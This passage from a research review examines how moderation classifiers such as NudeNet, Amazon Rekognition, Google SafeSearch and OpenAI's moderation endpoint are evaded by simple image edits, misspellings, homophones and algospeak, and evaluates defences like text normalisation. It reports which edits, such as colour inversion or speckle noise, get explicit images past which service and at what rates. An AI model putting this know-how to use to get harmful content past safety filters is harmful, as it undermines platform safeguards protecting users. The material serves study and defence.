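Other studies suggest that NudeNet often flags too much. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of images generated from prompts designed to elicit nudity, while LlavaGuard flagged 11.5% of the same images. For *VisualErase* (2026), researchers modified a generator to prevent nudity and examined 118 of its images. NudeNet flagged 36, but none contained recognisable explicit anatomy. The false positives included armour, covered people and puppets.

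Part of the problem is how researchers configure NudeNet's detector. It reports many body parts, and each team decides which ones count as nudity. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), 1,042 detections included 485 armpits and 195 bellies. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts only breasts and genitals, of either sex. Applying that rule to the same detections would leave 314, less than a third. Thresholds also vary, from 0.45 in that study to 0.6 in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) and 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026).

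*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that NudeNet also misses nudity, often when an image is low quality or the body parts are small. As the researchers strengthened their attack on an image generator, the pictures became more explicit but less clear, and beyond a certain point NudeNet flagged fewer of them. Someone relying on NudeNet would have concluded that the generator had become safer. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a nudity detector's overall accuracy was only 68% to 73% on images the researchers had hand-picked because the nudity was obvious.

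Such errors become harder to interpret when the images contain adversarial changes. Some tools add small perturbations to people's photographs to stop "nudification" software from producing nude versions. *BODYBENCH* (2026) used NudeNet and a second model to test four of these tools, and found that the models often undercounted bare skin, possibly because of the perturbations. A tool could therefore appear to have protected a photograph when it had only made the detectors miss bare skin.

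## Tests of commercial image-moderation services

Amazon, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their image classifiers secret, so outsiders cannot compute gradients for them, but anyone can edit a photograph before uploading it. Alecci and colleagues tested how often seven edits available in common photo software evade these classifiers. They sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch, without optimising the edits against any service.

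Three of the changes are fixed: converting the image to greyscale, inverting its colours, and reordering its red, green and blue channels. The other four, which can vary in strength, are two kinds of blur, random noise added to every pixel, and speckle noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

### A baseline for each service

The researchers first sent all three services the same 1,000 unaltered pornographic images from LSPD, a large dataset for training detectors. For each service, they kept only the images it flagged, which were 962 for Amazon, 985 for Google and 912 for OpenAI. They then altered these images and measured the share that the same service no longer flagged.

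The services return different kinds of results, so the team needed a rule for each to decide which images counted as unsafe. OpenAI supplies its own "flagged" verdict. An image counted as unsafe for Amazon if the service returned any moderation label, and for Google if the service rated at least one relevant category "likely" or "very likely".

A customer might choose different rules from the study's. According to AWS's *Rekognition / Client / detect_moderation_labels*, a customer might want to filter out nudity but allow suggestive images. If an edit changed Amazon's label from nudity to suggestive content, the study would count the image as caught, but this customer would publish it. The study therefore compares the three services only at particular settings, and other settings could change their ranking.

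### Limiting the damage to the image

Any image will pass if the blur is strong enough, because nothing harmful remains visible. To exclude such cases, Alecci and colleagues used a structural similarity score, which equals 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge. It compares small patches at the same position in the two images. For one patch, the standard formula is

similarity = (2m₁m₂ + a) / (m₁² + m₂² + a) × (2c + b) / (v₁ + v₂ + b)

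where m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and c is their covariance, which is high if both patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants a and b are small and prevent division by zero. The version in this study also compares shrunken copies of the images, so that coarse shapes count as well as fine detail.

For each image and each kind of blur or noise, the researchers took the strongest version that still scored at or above a chosen limit. They report results for several limits, including 0.6.

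An image can score 0.6 even when it is heavily distorted. Adding random noise with variance n to a patch with variance v barely changes the average brightness or the covariance, so the score is about 2v / (2v + n). This equals 0.6 when the noise varies more than the picture itself (n = 1.33v). The full score is more lenient still because it also uses shrunken copies, and shrinking an image averages out much of the noise. People can recognise objects through heavy noise, so these images may well have still looked explicit, but the study did not ask anyone to look at them.

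The score can also be too strict. Inverting a patch swaps its light and dark areas, so the covariance becomes −v and the second fraction falls to about −1. An inverted photograph therefore scores near the bottom of the scale although its outlines are intact. Alecci and colleagues did not apply the limit to inversion or to the other two fixed changes. The only evidence that people could still recognise the content after these three changes is the researchers' own judgement, which is reasonable for greyscale.

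### What passed

The table gives the number of flagged images that each service passed after each change. The counts come from the published percentages.

| Change | Amazon (of 962) | Google (of 985) | OpenAI (of 912) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 17 (1.8%) | 11 (1.1%) | 38 (4.2%) |
| Colour channels reordered | 30 (3.1%) | 8 (0.8%) | 12 (1.3%) |
| Colours inverted | 423 (44.0%) | 62 (6.3%) | 74 (8.1%) |
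| Speckle noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 438 (45.5%) | 312 (31.7%) | 277 (30.4%) |

Amazon's result for inverted colours stands out because, under the study's rule, Rekognition returned no label at all for 423 images whose originals it had labelled. Google and OpenAI differ so little on inversion and speckle noise that another sample of 1,000 images might reverse their order.

Inversion changes both colour and brightness, and the other rows help to separate their effects. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested 250 pornographic images and found that Google's service and Yahoo's open_nsfw detected red-tinted versions more easily than versions with other tints. The paper suggested that both relied on skin colour. If Amazon's current model depended mainly on skin colour, removing or scrambling the colours should have got many images past it, but these changes rarely worked.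 The model may instead depend on shading, which greyscale preserves and inversion reverses. Amazon's developers could check this by testing inverted greyscale images.

These rates exclude images that a service passed before they were edited. OpenAI passed 88 of the 1,000, Amazon 38 and Google 15. If all 1,000 are pornographic, and inversion did not cause a service to flag any image it had missed, then Amazon would pass 461 inverted images, OpenAI 162 and Google 77. OpenAI would then pass about twice as many as Google, although their rates are similar when only the originally flagged images are counted.

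The rates in the table are also for a single attempt using one change. Someone who tried all seven changes would succeed at least as often as with the best single change, and probably more often, but the paper does not report a combined rate.

In a separate test on OpenAI's endpoint, the researchers raised the strength of each adjustable change until the endpoint rated the image safe, without requiring the image to stay similar to the original. Every flagged image eventually passed with random noise, 99.6% passed with speckle noise, and 86% and 89% passed with the two blurs. Some of these images may have been unrecognisable by then. For both kinds of noise, the median image first passed at around 40% of the maximum strength tested, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the maximum themselves.

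Alecci and colleagues wanted to know whether moderation services built on foundation models are harder to evade. Their comparison doesn't establish this either way, because only OpenAI has disclosed what kind of model it uses. Building on GPT-4o did not make OpenAI's endpoint reliable against simple edits, and it let through more greyscale images than either of the other services.

### OpenAI's results on other kinds of content

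OpenAI's endpoint is free, so the team could afford to test it on two more datasets. They used the 3,010 UnsafeBench images in the sexual, violence and self-harm categories, and all 11,605 images in Hateful Memes, a collection from Meta in which the harm may depend on how a picture and its caption combine.

| Dataset | Flagged before alteration | Greyscale | Channels reordered | Colours inverted |
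|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPD | 912 of 1,000 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| UnsafeBench, three categories | 704 of 3,010 | 16.3% | 16.9% | 34.7% |
| Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 13.6% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

Inversion was about four times as effective on UnsafeBench as on LSPD. LSPD consists of similar, mostly unmistakable images, while UnsafeBench is more varied. The endpoint may therefore have scored many UnsafeBench images only just above its flagging threshold, so that a small drop in score left them unflagged. Alecci and colleagues could test this explanation by comparing the scores the endpoint returns for the unaltered images in the two datasets.

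Averaged over all the changes, self-harm images in UnsafeBench were the easiest to get past the endpoint, followed by sexual images, while violent images were the hardest at most of the similarity limits. The paper does not report how many of the 704 flagged images were in each category, so the self-harm result could be based on a small number of images.

The endpoint passed 2,306 of the 3,010 unaltered UnsafeBench images, or 76.6%. This is not a miss rate, because the dataset's annotators labelled some images safe, even in the "violence" category, for example, and the endpoint was right to pass those. If all 704 flags were correct, the endpoint missed 30% of the unsafe images if there were 1,000 of them (296 missed), or 65% if there were 2,000 (1,296 missed). Calculating the actual miss rate requires the labels, which the researchers set aside because earlier work had found errors in them.

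Similarly, the Hateful Memes figures do not measure how well the endpoint detects hate. OpenAI's hate and harassment categories apply only to text, and the team submitted each meme as an image without a transcript. The endpoint must have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. Alecci and colleagues concluded that simple edits affect the detection of hateful memes, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that edits often change whether the endpoint flags a meme.

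### Earlier tests

Researchers began testing these services with noise in 2017, when Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added speckle noise to 100 ordinary photographs. They increased the noise in steps of five percentage points until none of Google's labels fitted the original image. On average, this required noise in about one-seventh of the colour values. The service labelled a noisy teapot "biology" and a noisy aeroplane "bird". It also failed to find faces or read text in noisy images that people could easily make out. Applying a noise filter before the analysis restored most of the original output.

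Hosseini and colleagues warned that the same technique could get inappropriate images past a filter, but they tested only labels, faces and text, not SafeSearch ratings. Goodman and Wei, who worked at Baidu, also tested ordinary labels in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), using pictures of cats. They found that Gaussian and speckle noise fooled Google, Microsoft and the smaller company Clarifai nearly every time, while Amazon still labelled more than half of the altered images correctly. Amazon did best on cats in 2019 but poorly on inverted pornography in 2026, which suggests that robustness in one task is a weak predictor of robustness in another, although Amazon may also have changed its models in between.

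Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested moderation verdicts directly in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*. They chose 100 pornographic and 100 violent images and reported how many each service flagged before any alteration. Google flagged 90 of the pornographic images, Amazon 84 and Microsoft 54. Google flagged only 30 of the violent images. Converting those 30 to greyscale got 31% of them through, so 79% of all the violent images would pass (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.31). Most of these needed no editing, and a study of flagged images alone would leave them out.

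Converting flagged pornographic images to greyscale got 11% of them past Amazon's service and 4% past Google's in the 2019 study, compared with 1.8% and 1.1% in the 2026 study. The services may have improved, but the 2019 figures represent only about nine and four images, and the two studies used different pictures.

Li and colleagues also tried a more careful attack, which alters a few pixels at a time and uses the service's confidence score to choose the next ones. It got 54% of flagged pornographic images past Microsoft, 34% past Baidu and 19% past Alibaba. The successful images were almost unchanged, with similarity scores above 0.9. Strong enough speckle noise got every flagged image past all five services, so an attacker who doesn't mind visible damage has little need for the more careful attack.

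### Changes copied from users

*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) took its alterations from users, whereas the researchers in the studies above chose their own. The team collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Three annotators identified 240 toxic images that users had deliberately altered to get past moderation. The team sorted the alterations into 21 types and built a testing program, OASIS, that applies each type to pictures of harmful text. The test did not include nude or violent photographs.

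OASIS counts only messages that a service caught before alteration. Wang and colleagues found that several types of change got 100% of these messages past at least one service. But the most effective changes were often ones that users seldom made. Scribbling over the text appeared in 46% of the altered user images but got only 6% to 34% of abusive messages past the five services. The table compares a plain average over the 21 types with an average that weights each type by how often users chose it.

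| Service | Abusive messages that passed, plain average | Weighted by users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 62% | 52% |
| Baidu | 57% | 48% |
| Google | 56% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 48% | 33% |
| Tencent | 41% | 36% |

The weighted figures are the better estimate of what these services would face in practice, and they are still high. But they are also biased, because the researchers could collect only images that the platforms had not removed. Google's row is also uncertain, because SafeSearch has no category for abusive language and the paper does not explain how the team obtained a verdict on abuse from it.

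Unlike Alecci and colleagues, this team had people check its images. Twenty crowd workers rated 210 of them, ten for each type of change, and gave average scores of 4.46 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.05 for realism. Because these averages cover all the types, a few types could still be unreadable. The paper describes mirrored text as hard for people to understand without flipping the picture back, yet mirroring got at least 86% of abusive messages past every service.

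The researchers could not retrain the commercial services, so they retrained a research system that reads the text in an image and then classifies it. Its failure rates fell from 44–100% to 4–36%, and its accuracy on the original test set held steady. But all the altered examples they added to the training data were toxic, and they report no test on harmless text altered in the same ways. The system may partly have learned to treat garbled text as toxic, much as the model fine-tuned on SmuggleBench seems to have learned what disguised messages look like.

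### Responses from the companies

Another team fooled Cloud Vision with changes too small for people to notice, and in December 2017 Fortune (2017) reported that Google and other large technology companies were working on such attacks. An article carried by Zeus News quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the company planned to update Cloud Vision to defend against them. Li and colleagues reported their 2019 findings to the affected providers and received positive acknowledgements, but do not describe any resulting fixes.

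None of the three companies in the 2026 study appears to have responded to it publicly, and the paper mentions no contact with them. AWS advertises Rekognition as a way to build a "reliable content moderation solution" without machine-learning expertise. Customers without that expertise are the least likely to test the service on altered images before relying on it. Alecci and colleagues recommend that platforms run such tests regularly and use these services as one of several layers of moderation.

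## How people evade moderation on real platforms

Laboratory attacks and tests of live services show what can get past a classifier. To find out what people actually do, researchers have collected posts from Instagram, Weibo and other platforms, and interviewed some of the people who write them. They miss posts that a platform removed before they could collect them, and posts disguised too well for them to recognise. Their results show which methods people use, but rarely how often those methods succeed.

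### Misspelt hashtags on Instagram

In April 2012 Instagram began restricting hashtags used to promote eating disorders, and some users began to misspell them. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied the response, and *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same posts further.

The researchers collected the posts in late 2014. They could not search for many of the banned hashtags, so they started from nine related ones that Instagram still allowed and used them to find others. They found 17 restricted hashtags with 672 variant spellings. About 2.4 million posts, dating back to January 2011, contained at least one of these hashtags or variants.

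Stewart and colleagues measured how far a variant was from the original hashtag by edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace. "#anarexia" is one edit from "#anorexia", and "#anarexyia" is two. Variants appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts, and their frequency rose by 13.1 percentage points after Instagram's ban. Twitter did not restrict these hashtags, and only 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 tweets contained a variant. That share did not change significantly in April 2012. This comparison is good evidence that the ban caused much of the misspelling on Instagram.

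However, the 51.9% figure probably overstates deliberate evasion. Most posts with variants contained one that was a single edit from the original, and the three most common of these spellings included "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which people would write even without a ban. The search method may also have inflated the figure, because it could miss posts that carried only a banned hashtag. Variants three or four edits away became more frequent over time, but a larger edit distance does not always make a word harder to recognise, since the most common variant at each distance was a name with digits added.

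Newcomers used more spelling variants than established members, and their variants differed more from the standard spellings. They returned to standard spellings as they stayed longer. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a hashtag of their own. Some may instead have been banned users who returned with new accounts and disguised their posts more carefully. The data cannot separate these explanations because they do not link a person's new account to an earlier one.

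Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with spelling variants attracted more engagement. When Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same person, posts with more distant variants got slightly more likes but no more comments. An extra edit was associated with a much smaller increase in likes than an extra hashtag was.

Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) adds that posts with variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community. The university's headline also says that banning words "makes it worse", but the study cannot establish this because its data lack the posts that people never wrote or never found because of the ban. Chancellor suggested keeping the hashtags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help when someone selects one.

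### Misspellings collected from real posts

Programs such as TextBugger search for a small change that fools a particular classifier. People misspell words without testing them against a classifier, and often don't know whether the misspelling makes any difference. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of human-written misspellings, therefore counts a text as altered whether or not it fools a model.

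In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 human-written variants from online text and built an attack program, ANTHRO, that chooses from them. It succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. In comparisons by lay and professional judges, ANTHRO's texts did 50% better than TextBugger's at preserving the meaning and 40% better at passing for human writing.

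The second comparison matters because a filter can treat strange spelling as a warning sign, and a misspelling many people already use looks less suspicious than one a program has just invented. But the success rates are for a program that borrows human spellings, so they don't show how often the people who first wrote those spellings got past a filter. Such a collection also leaves out spellings that appeared only in posts removed before researchers could gather them.

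### Altered images in advertisements

Spammers have more reason than most users to try to evade moderation, since they earn money from posts that stay online. Yuan and colleagues studied pornographic images posted on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, to advertise websites, apps and messaging accounts. From March to August 2018, they downloaded about 4.04 million images. On Tieba, their program repeatedly checked the newest posts in 63 busy forums to save images before moderators deleted them. On Weibo, it collected images from comments on popular accounts' posts.

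The team then built a detector for altered advertisements. It looked for text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs contact details, and then examined each person in the picture separately. This approach relies on spammers having to leave some of the sexual content visible to attract customers. The detector found 4,353 images, about one in a thousand. In a test on 500 labelled images, 91% of the images it flagged were altered advertisements, and it found 85% of the altered advertisements in the set. Half of the test images were advertisements, but advertisements were far rarer in the crawl, so the 91% figure does not apply there.

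| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid images | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some images had several alterations. All of these are visible changes that ordinary photo software can make.

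Yuan and colleagues ran the images through four detectors. Yahoo's open_nsfw caught 39.7%, Baidu's service 35.5%, Google's about 30% and Clarifai's 28.5%, while 35.6% of the images got past all four. These rates are low partly because the team kept only images that at least one detector had missed. If the crawl had also contained 4,353 advertisements that every detector caught, Yahoo's rate over the combined set would have been 70%.

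The researchers also looked for adversarial images like those studied in laboratories, with changes almost too small to see, and found none. But they looked only for images that evaded all four detectors. An image optimised against one detector often fails against others, so they would have missed a spammer's image that fooled only Baidu's detector.

The evidence still suggests that evaders mostly make simple changes that leave the content readable. The spammers had the motive and organisation to do more. They posted from about 3,550 accounts, 1,676 of them stolen from legitimate users, and one image appeared 4,171 times. Wang and colleagues collected altered pictures of text for their OASIS tests and also found that scribbling over the words was the most common method. If a blur or a sticker keeps an advertisement online for a few hours, computing gradients would add work for little benefit.

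Two things weaken this conclusion. First, researchers can find visible alterations more easily, because an image with an imperceptible change would look like one the moderation system had missed. Second, most posts in these studies date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Language models have since made it easy to rewrite a post many times, as the attacks in *EvoHarmBench* show. In that study, however, a program rather than users rewrote the posts, which came from user reports.

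### Homophones on Weibo

Some people evade moderation to discuss politics. Weibo users have long replaced censored words with others that sound similar, which is easy in Chinese because many characters share a pronunciation. For example, they used "river crab" in place of "harmonise", a slang term for censorship, because the two sound almost the same in Chinese.

Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, automated the practice of replacing censored words with homophones. They selected 608 of 4,441 censored posts from Freeweibo, a site that collects posts from popular Weibo accounts and detects which ones have disappeared. They estimated which words had triggered the censorship and replaced them with homophones made from common characters. For each word, their program chose at random among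 20 high-scoring candidates, so that censors could not simply ban one substitute.

The researchers posted both versions of each text from 12 new accounts and checked every minute for 48 hours whether they were still visible.

| Outcome | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts prepared | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
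| Disappeared in other ways, including account closure | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Removed posts with homophones lasted 3.94 hours on average, compared with 1.3 hours for removed posts with the original wording, so Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues report that homophones tripled a post's lifetime. But the comparison includes only the posts in the third row of the table and leaves out 195 of the 226 original posts that became visible and later disappeared. Nearly the same number of posts survived in both groups, so homophones kept some posts up for a few extra hours at best.

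More than half of the original posts also survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. The researchers suggest that censors were more lenient with new accounts that had no followers, and that some of the topics were no longer sensitive. A popular account writing about current events might get different results.

To test readability, the team showed the altered posts to 22 native speakers and told them that some words had been replaced by homophones. The readers reported no difficulty in 97% of cases but correctly guessed all the original words in only 30%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap when people claimed to recognise messages hidden in reviews but typed only part of them. The gap matters less here because a reader can follow a political argument without recovering every word. Still, the 97% measures only how well people thought they understood the posts.

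### Why people use algospeak

Algospeak is the practice of altering or replacing words that a writer expects a platform's algorithm to suppress. Common examples are "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide". It is most closely associated with TikTok, where creators use it in captions, hashtags and on-screen text.

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada. To recruit them, the team compiled 70 known algospeak terms from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for videos that used those terms, and messaged 198 of their creators. The participants included sex educators, LGBTQ+ creators, comedians and someone who made videos about books.

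Most of the creators had received violation notices from TikTok, and they described the videos involved as harmless. For example, a queer creator said that TikTok kept removing posts in which they reclaimed an anti-gay slur, and the book reviewer disguised the word "murder" when discussing fiction. Others had received no notice but suspected shadowbanning, in which a platform limits a post's visibility without telling its author. One creator said that TikTok had suppressed the same video ten times before the eleventh upload reached viewers. Repeated uploading of this kind is a slow, manual black-box attack in which the creator uses view counts instead of a toxicity score to judge whether a post got through.

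View counts are an unreliable sign of shadowbanning, because a video may simply be unpopular. Three participants thought that some creators wrongly blamed shadowbanning, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Some also added the phrase "fake body" to videos of people in revealing clothes because they believed this would stop TikTok from treating the videos as nudity. The researchers had no access to TikTok's decisions, so they could not check whether this or any other substitution worked.

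The interviews show that some people disguise their words to discuss health, sexuality or their own identity, but not what proportion of algospeak users do so. This is because the researchers excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence or extremism when recruiting participants, and fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted took part. The judgement that the videos were harmless also rests largely on what their creators said. The spammers on Tieba and Weibo had very different motives, and the people behind the Instagram posts fit neither group, since many may have been ill themselves while promoting something dangerous to others. A better estimate would require people to label the topic of each post in a random sample of posts containing a particular substitute.

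A sex educator who writes "seggs" instead of "sex" is trying to avoid a false positive. This is not evasion under the usual definition, because her content was never harmful. But a classifier trained to detect the substitute could flag her video along with the posts it was meant to catch.

Many creators also disliked having to write this way. One complained of spending more time dodging moderation than making useful videos, although others said their audiences found the substitutes funny. In an interview published by the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship" and says it falls disproportionately on already marginalised users.

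### How substitute words wear out

A substitute for a sensitive word is useful only once it is widely known, but by then the platform can learn to detect it too. Klug explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that users then move on to new codes, images or gestures. The creators in his study thought that TikTok quickly recognised spellings with a digit or symbol in place of a letter, while a new word such as "unalive" lasted longer. When they believed that TikTok could detect their written substitutes, some switched to emoji or gestures, or whispered the sensitive word.

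Most of the evidence for the platform's side of this cycle is what users believe. The one direct observation comes from June 2022, when the researchers searched TikTok for their 70 terms. Three returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline. Two were puns on "suicide" and the third stood for cannabis. TikTok had clearly added these terms to its search restrictions, but this does not prove that it also removed videos containing them.

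A platform cannot safely ban every substitute it learns, because many are ordinary words. Some TikTok users wrote "swimmers" to mean vaccinated people, for example, and a ban on the word would also affect videos about swimming. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that on Weibo, each censored word's homophones matched an average of 47,000 unrelated posts a day. Across 422 censored words, this comes to nearly 20 million posts, or about 20% of Weibo's daily total. A human censor reading 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check one day's matches for a single word.

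These figures are rough. A post that matched two censored words would count twice, which makes the total too high. But the calculation averages over a word's homophones, so banning all of them at once would affect more posts than estimated.

Users can disguise their posts only so far, because each new disguise makes a post harder to understand. Fillies and colleagues define a "Majority Understandable Modulation" point, beyond which most people in a given setting can no longer follow most of a conversation. Past that point, only insiders understand the algospeak. Random homophones are hard to ban, but readers have to work out each one. A shared substitute is easier for both readers and moderators to learn.

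The theory assumes that a malicious writer wants to reach as many people as possible, but someone writing for a small community may be content with a code that outsiders cannot read. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this in eating-disorder videos, where images and sounds carry meanings that members recognise and text filters cannot detect. These meanings also change with events and popular culture, so a picture that was harmless when annotators labelled it may later promote an eating disorder.

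## Tests of defences

Platforms cannot ban every new spelling, but they can try to undo alterations before scoring a post, or use a classifier that copes better with altered text. Researchers have tested both approaches, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker could respond to the defence. If researchers choose the alterations before adding the defence, a good result shows only that the defence handles those alterations. In a harder test, the attacker searches for new alterations with the defence in place, as a spammer would after their posts stopped appearing.

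### Restoring the spelling

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built a filter to undo the random alterations they had used to lower Perspective's scores. The filter searches each comment for words on a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike symbols, inserted punctuation and repeated letters. It replaces any disguised term with the plain one and sends the result to Perspective. When about half the characters in the insults were altered, the filter brought the average score back to within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments. When nearly every character was altered, it did so for 20, and the largest shortfall was 0.26. The filter almost doubled the processing time.

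The test conditions favoured the filter. The researchers drew its list of 23 terms from the same 24 comments, so every altered word was on the list. They also altered the words at random, without trying to get past the filter. They left swapped letters, as in "stuipd", and letters built from several symbols to future work.

A second filter addressed false positives by deleting negated insults. Perspective scored a comment ending "they are NOT idiots" at 0.86, which fell to 0.25 after the filter removed "NOT idiots". But the filter would also shorten "Are you sure you are not idiots?" to "Are you sure you are", so an attacker could use it to hide an insult.

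A more general method needs no list of insults. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. The network predicts the word the writer intended from the first letter, the last letter, the letters in between without their order, and the surrounding words. "Stuipd" and "stupid" give the network the same input, so swapping inner letters has no effect.

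The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the researchers tried three ways of handling words outside it. They left an unrecognised word as it was, passed it to a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replaced it with the neutral word "a". They then attacked BERT, which they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attacker tried every permitted one-letter edit against the defence and BERT together until one changed the classification. The table gives the percentage of reviews that BERT classified correctly.

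| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Word recognition, second network for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Word recognition, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

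The most accurate recogniser did not give the best protection. With the second network, it got 6.9 words in 100 wrong, compared with 10.6 when it used "a", yet BERT was slightly safer with "a". Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = number of different outputs / number of misspellings tried

Suppose an attacker tries 100 misspellings of "foolish" and the recogniser restores 90 of them. If it leaves the other ten as they are, the classifier receives eleven different inputs, and the attacker has ten chances to find one that works. If it turns all ten into "a", the classifier receives only two different inputs, "foolish" and "a".

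However, replacing unknown words lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% in a second task, judging whether two sentences meant the same, because the recogniser changed correctly spelt names. In moderation, the recogniser would also replace a new insult it didn't know with "a", which would hide the insult from the classifier.

This attacker did adapt to the defence, but it could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and it could not add spaces or use letters from other alphabets. The experiment also used film reviews rather than abusive text.

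### One word through a pipeline

Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of a character to a single form, and its broader versions also turn decorative letters into plain ones, such as a Gothic "𝔗" into "T". It does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that Unicode publishes separate lists of these confusable characters, which software has to apply as an extra step.

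*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written text, describes a program that cleans text in sequence. It replaces look-alike characters using a table, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, separates accents from letters and deletes the accents, removes invisible characters, and collapses extra spaces. The table below follows two words through the main steps, then through two added steps, digit replacement and word recognition. The first word is "foolish" with a Cyrillic "о", an invisible character, a zero, an accent and two swapped letters. The second is Morón, a city in Argentina.

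| Step | Disguised insult | Harmless name |
|---|---|---|
| Text as posted | fо0lsíh | Morón |
| Replace look-alike letters | fo0lsíh | Morón |
| Delete accents | fo0lsih | Moron |
| Delete invisible characters | fo0lsih, now without the hidden character | Moron |
| Replace digits that stand for letters | foolsih | Moron |
| Recognise the word | foolish | moron |

The pipeline recovers the insult, but it also turns "Morón" in "My family is from Morón" into "moron", so a classifier may flag the sentence. Every step that merges different spellings can merge a harmless word with a harmful one. For example, replacing 4 with "a" and 5 with "s" would turn "room 455" into "room ass".

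Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, avoid some of these errors in a Polish safety classifier. Their program replaces look-alike characters, rejoins spaced-out words, collapses repeated letters and reverses digit substitutions, but leaves numbers, web addresses and accents alone. They tested it on 520 prompts with five labels each, such as hate or crime, and measured the share of label decisions that changed when they altered the text.

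| Alteration | Decisions changed, no defence | Decisions changed, text restored |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inserted | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Letters repeated | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Restoration worked well on single alterations but prevented little more than a third of the changes when the researchers combined several. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that their program mostly reverses alterations they had made themselves, so the test does not cover an attacker who adapts. It also leaves out harmless cases like Morón, because all 520 prompts were harmful. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) includes a separate task that could fill part of this gap, in which a model must restore disguised harmless sentences.

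The stage at which a platform restores text also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* first cleaned both the training data and the incoming text, but found that cleaning the training data removed altered examples the classifier could have learned from. It now trains on raw text and cleans only incoming text.

Defences that try to restore the original text cannot undo every disguise. Kahu and Ahuja suggest treating underscores as spaces. This could split words that writers joined on purpose, and it would not separate words that run together without any mark. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) cut some classifiers' recall by more than half by misspelling toxic words or adding harmless ones. They propose a network that uses spelling and context to clean up the representation of a misspelt word. But a comment that is only padded with harmless words,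 or that uses a code word, has no misspelling to clean up.

### Reading the text as it appears on screen

Deleting invisible characters also fails against two encoding tricks in *Bad Characters*. Removing direction controls leaves the letters in their scrambled stored order, and removing backspaces leaves the letters they were meant to erase. *Bad Characters* therefore proposes rendering the text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the classifier receives what a person would see.

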